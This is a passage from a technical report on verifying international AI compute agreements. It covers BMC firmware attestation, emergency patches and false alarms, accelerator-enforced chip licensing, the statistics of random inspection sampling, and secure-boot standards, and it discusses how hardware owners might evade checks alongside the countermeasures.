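The verifier could instead accept any firmware signed with a key that the owner has registered. The owner could then install patches without asking, and the verifier could distinguish them from an intruder's firmware. But the owner can use the same key to sign firmware that omits the agent, so the verifier can tell who is responsible for an image but not what is in it.

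To learn what is in the image, the authority can ask the owner for the source code, read it, and compile it. The build must be reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical image. The authority then compares the hash of its image with the measurement from the server. If they match, the server started from the code that the authority read.

A reviewer can reproduce the firmware's hash only if the build leaves out details that vary, such as the date or the name of the engineer's computer. The owner also has to supply the signatures separately, because the reviewer doesn't have the owner's private key. A company could show the source code to the authority in confidence, though publishing it would let outsiders check it too.

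A matching hash doesn't prove that the code is harmless. An owner could hide a small change in a sensor driver that makes the agent report too little power. Reviewers would have to read the code carefully, though normally only the parts that had changed since the last approved version.

### An emergency patch and a false alarm

In the earlier example, attackers begin exploiting a flaw on a Friday evening. The owner has 10,000 eight-GPU servers with a vendor-signed SPL and has registered its own second-layer key with the authority.

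1. On Friday night, the owner's engineers fix the BMC's web server, build a new image and sign it with the registered key.
2. On Saturday morning, they test the image on a few machines and send it to the rest. Every BMC restarts with the fix.
3. At the next attestation, the second-layer key matches the authority's records but the hash of the kernel package is unknown. The authority's software raises 10,000 alarms.
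4. All the alarms involve the same hash and a registered key, so the authority treats them as a single unreviewed update. It asks the owner for the source code.
5. On Monday, a reviewer rebuilds the image and gets the same hash. The changes affect only the web server, so the reviewer approves the hash and the alarms close.

The owner fixed the servers on Saturday instead of waiting until Monday, but the authority had no assurance about the new firmware for two days. The owner could have removed the agent and used 80,000 GPUs for 48 hours, or about 3.8 million GPU-hours, before the review found the change.

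False alarms of this kind are a known problem with attestation. Ruffin and colleagues found that unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail Keylime's checks. According to *PRA-TLS*, generating rules automatically as software changes can reduce the problem. The owner could also help by sending the new hash and source before installing the patch. If alarms remained common, the authority's staff might start closing them without looking.

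### What happens after a bad report

A bad report doesn't stop the server, so somebody has to act on it. They also have to act on a missing report, or an owner could avoid scrutiny by blocking the BMC's messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and notes that nuclear inspectors may presume that refusal indicates a deeper violation.

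The authority might respond with an inspection. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend using a cheap, continuous check on exported chips and sending inspectors when it shows something unusual. BMC attestation could be that check. But they say the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lacks the money and staff for routine visits. They suggest accredited private auditors do some of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet.

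Fines or other legal penalties would give companies a reason to keep the agent. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that hardware checks don't create accountability by themselves and that legal liability can give commercial actors the missing incentive. Liability would do less to deter a government that was secretly breaking a treaty, because there may be no court that can punish it.

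The authority could also refuse to renew the owner's operating licence. This may be the fastest response, because the machines could stop without an inspector or a court, but it depends on which part of the machine enforces the licence.

### Licences that the accelerator enforces

Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) gives a detailed design for "offline licensing", which other researchers had already proposed. An AI chip with this feature stops working when its licence runs out. A licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that specifies one chip, a licence number and a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

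After its own secure boot, the chip:

1. looks for a licence with its own identity, a valid signature and a number higher than any it has used before
2. stops computing and asks for a licence if it doesn't find one
3. otherwise records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to a meter
4. counts down as it works, and looks for another licence when the meter reaches zero.

To enforce licensing, the chip needs signed firmware, rollback protection and some memory that its owner can't alter. Petrie found public documents suggesting that NVIDIA's H100 had all three, so a firmware update might add licensing to chips already sold. It was unclear how much room the H100 had to record used licences. If only tens or hundreds of one-way bits were free, each licence would have to last longer. Alternatively, the chip could avoid keeping a record by sending the regulator a fresh random number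 each time it needed permission.

Owners might save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more, the regulator require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences. The regulator could similarly require a good report from the BMC. If each licence lasts a week and the regulator stops renewing them after a bad report, an owner with no saved licences can use the GPUs for at most about another week. The week would also give an honest owner time to explain an emergency patch.

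A licence with an expiry date binds the owner only if the accelerator enforces it, because an owner that has re-keyed the BMC can install firmware that ignores the date. In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is part of the GPU's firmware, which the chip maker signs, so replacing the BMC's firmware doesn't let the owner evade the licence. Owners can therefore be allowed to change the BMC's firmware only if they can't also change the GPU's.

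Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that deployment might be possible within a year. Two years later, Ansari was more cautious, rating a licensing system based on existing commercial security features as "near-term" but saying that a system able to resist a determined government still needed research. Ansari considered remote shutdown politically speculative because many states would not accept one party having that much power over their chips.

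*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether existing secure boot is strong enough to protect a licensing system, and how to manage licences for hundreds of thousands of chips. It cites Intel On Demand, which sells licences to unlock functions on Intel chips, as a working commercial example. But Intel's customers have much less reason to attack the system than a government facing a shutdown of its chips would.

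Koopmanschap and Barten see licensing as a way to reduce inspectors' continuing work. They don't specify how to respond to a detected violation. An authority would have to settle this in advance, including how long an owner could keep operating while disputing a bad report.

### Checking a random sample of boards

Physical inspections can find replaced cards and altered wiring that attestation misses. Inspectors don't have to open every server. If a fraction f of the servers have been altered and inspectors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

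1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 1% altered and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The formula assumes that inspectors could pick the same server twice. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to tampering with AI model files, gives the exact version for a sample without repeats. For N servers of which m are altered, it is

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 10,000 servers with 100 altered, the exact chance is 95.3%, compared with 95.1% from the simpler formula. The size of the fleet makes little difference, so 300 checks would also give about 95% for a fleet of 100,000.

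| Share of servers altered | 50 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |

Sampling is more likely to catch an owner that has altered much of its fleet than one that has altered only a few servers. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about random audits in general. If only 10 of the 10,000 servers were altered, inspectors would have to check about 2,600 servers for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Those 10 servers contain 80 GPUs, so missing them may be acceptable if the rules concern only very large training runs.

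These figures hold only if the servers are chosen at random. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors arrive at short notice and specify by identifier which chips they want to see. At two hours per server, ten technicians would need seven or eight working days for 300 checks, so an owner could use its update system to restore approved firmware on the remaining servers overnight unless the inspectors had first disconnected the BMCs from the network.

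The inventory also has to be complete, because inspectors can't select a server that isn't on the list. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS's records of exported chips show cumulative shipments, not what each building holds now. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although one category of approved data centre must keep them and report twice a year. An authority would need similar logs that covered BMCs, cards and TPMs as well as GPUs.

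Finally, the check has to be reliable. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to Supermicro, who allegedly showed inspectors non-working copies of servers, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, after shipping the real ones to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors make sure the equipment works and, ideally, use cryptographic attestation from a running chip to confirm its serial number. For a BMC, the inspector should read the flash directly, since the installed firmware could return a false copy of itself.

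An imperfect check reduces the effective value of f. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for inspecting AI chips, makes a similar adjustment by multiplying the chance of choosing a relevant chip by the chance that it contains evidence. If 1% of boards are altered and inspectors recognise an altered board only half the time, 300 checks give a 78% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%. They would need about 600 checks to reach 95%. If the owner can't produce a selected server, inspectors should count that as a failure, because otherwise the owner could hide altered servers by claiming to have lost them.

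Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This could show that the chips haven't left the region. It would be less informative for BMC cards, because an owner could keep the original cards in storage and send those.

### What verification proposals and security standards ask of secure boot

Security standards for AI data centres put their strictest boot requirements on the accelerators. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a draft standard for protecting advanced AI models from the most capable governments. In the draft, accelerators with access to a protected model must:

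- accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker controls the host
- check each start-up from a hardware root of trust
- sign their boot measurements with a protected key, so that a remote party can verify them.

The data centre must also monitor these reports continuously and keep a log that reveals tampering.

For other components, which would include BMCs, the draft refers to existing rules such as CNSSI 1253, a US instruction for national-security systems. Thiergart and colleagues say that it requires boot checks on all components that support them. The draft's boot controls don't specify who should hold a BMC's keys, so a data centre could apparently meet them with owner-signed BMC firmware alongside accelerators locked to the manufacturer's. But the draft is designed to stop spies and disloyal staff from stealing models, not to stop a data centre's owner from deceiving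 the verifier.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes that assumption. It also calls for secure-boot hardware designs that are openly published and closely examined, and for a way to check that a finished chip matches its design. Neither the designs nor the checks were ready when the paper appeared in 2025. The paper warns that countries may have to replace AI chips that aren't secure enough.

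A verifier also needs to know which checks were on when the machine started, since a board running approved firmware might accept any other firmware too. Petrie wants chips to report their rollback setting, to show that they can no longer run firmware from before the licensing update. Engel's test plan requires the TPM's values to change when someone moves the security jumper, swaps the production key for the development key, or alters the SPL, U-Boot or Linux. The plan is more specific on this point than the boot controls in the SL5 draft.

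Engel's list of measurements does not include whether the AST2600's secure boot is on. The SPL could record that setting, but if secure boot is off, the owner could replace the SPL and falsify the record. An inspector could instead install an SPL with a bad signature and see whether the BMC starts it. If the BMC rejects it and the chip's settings are permanently locked, the result should hold as long as the same chip stays on the board.
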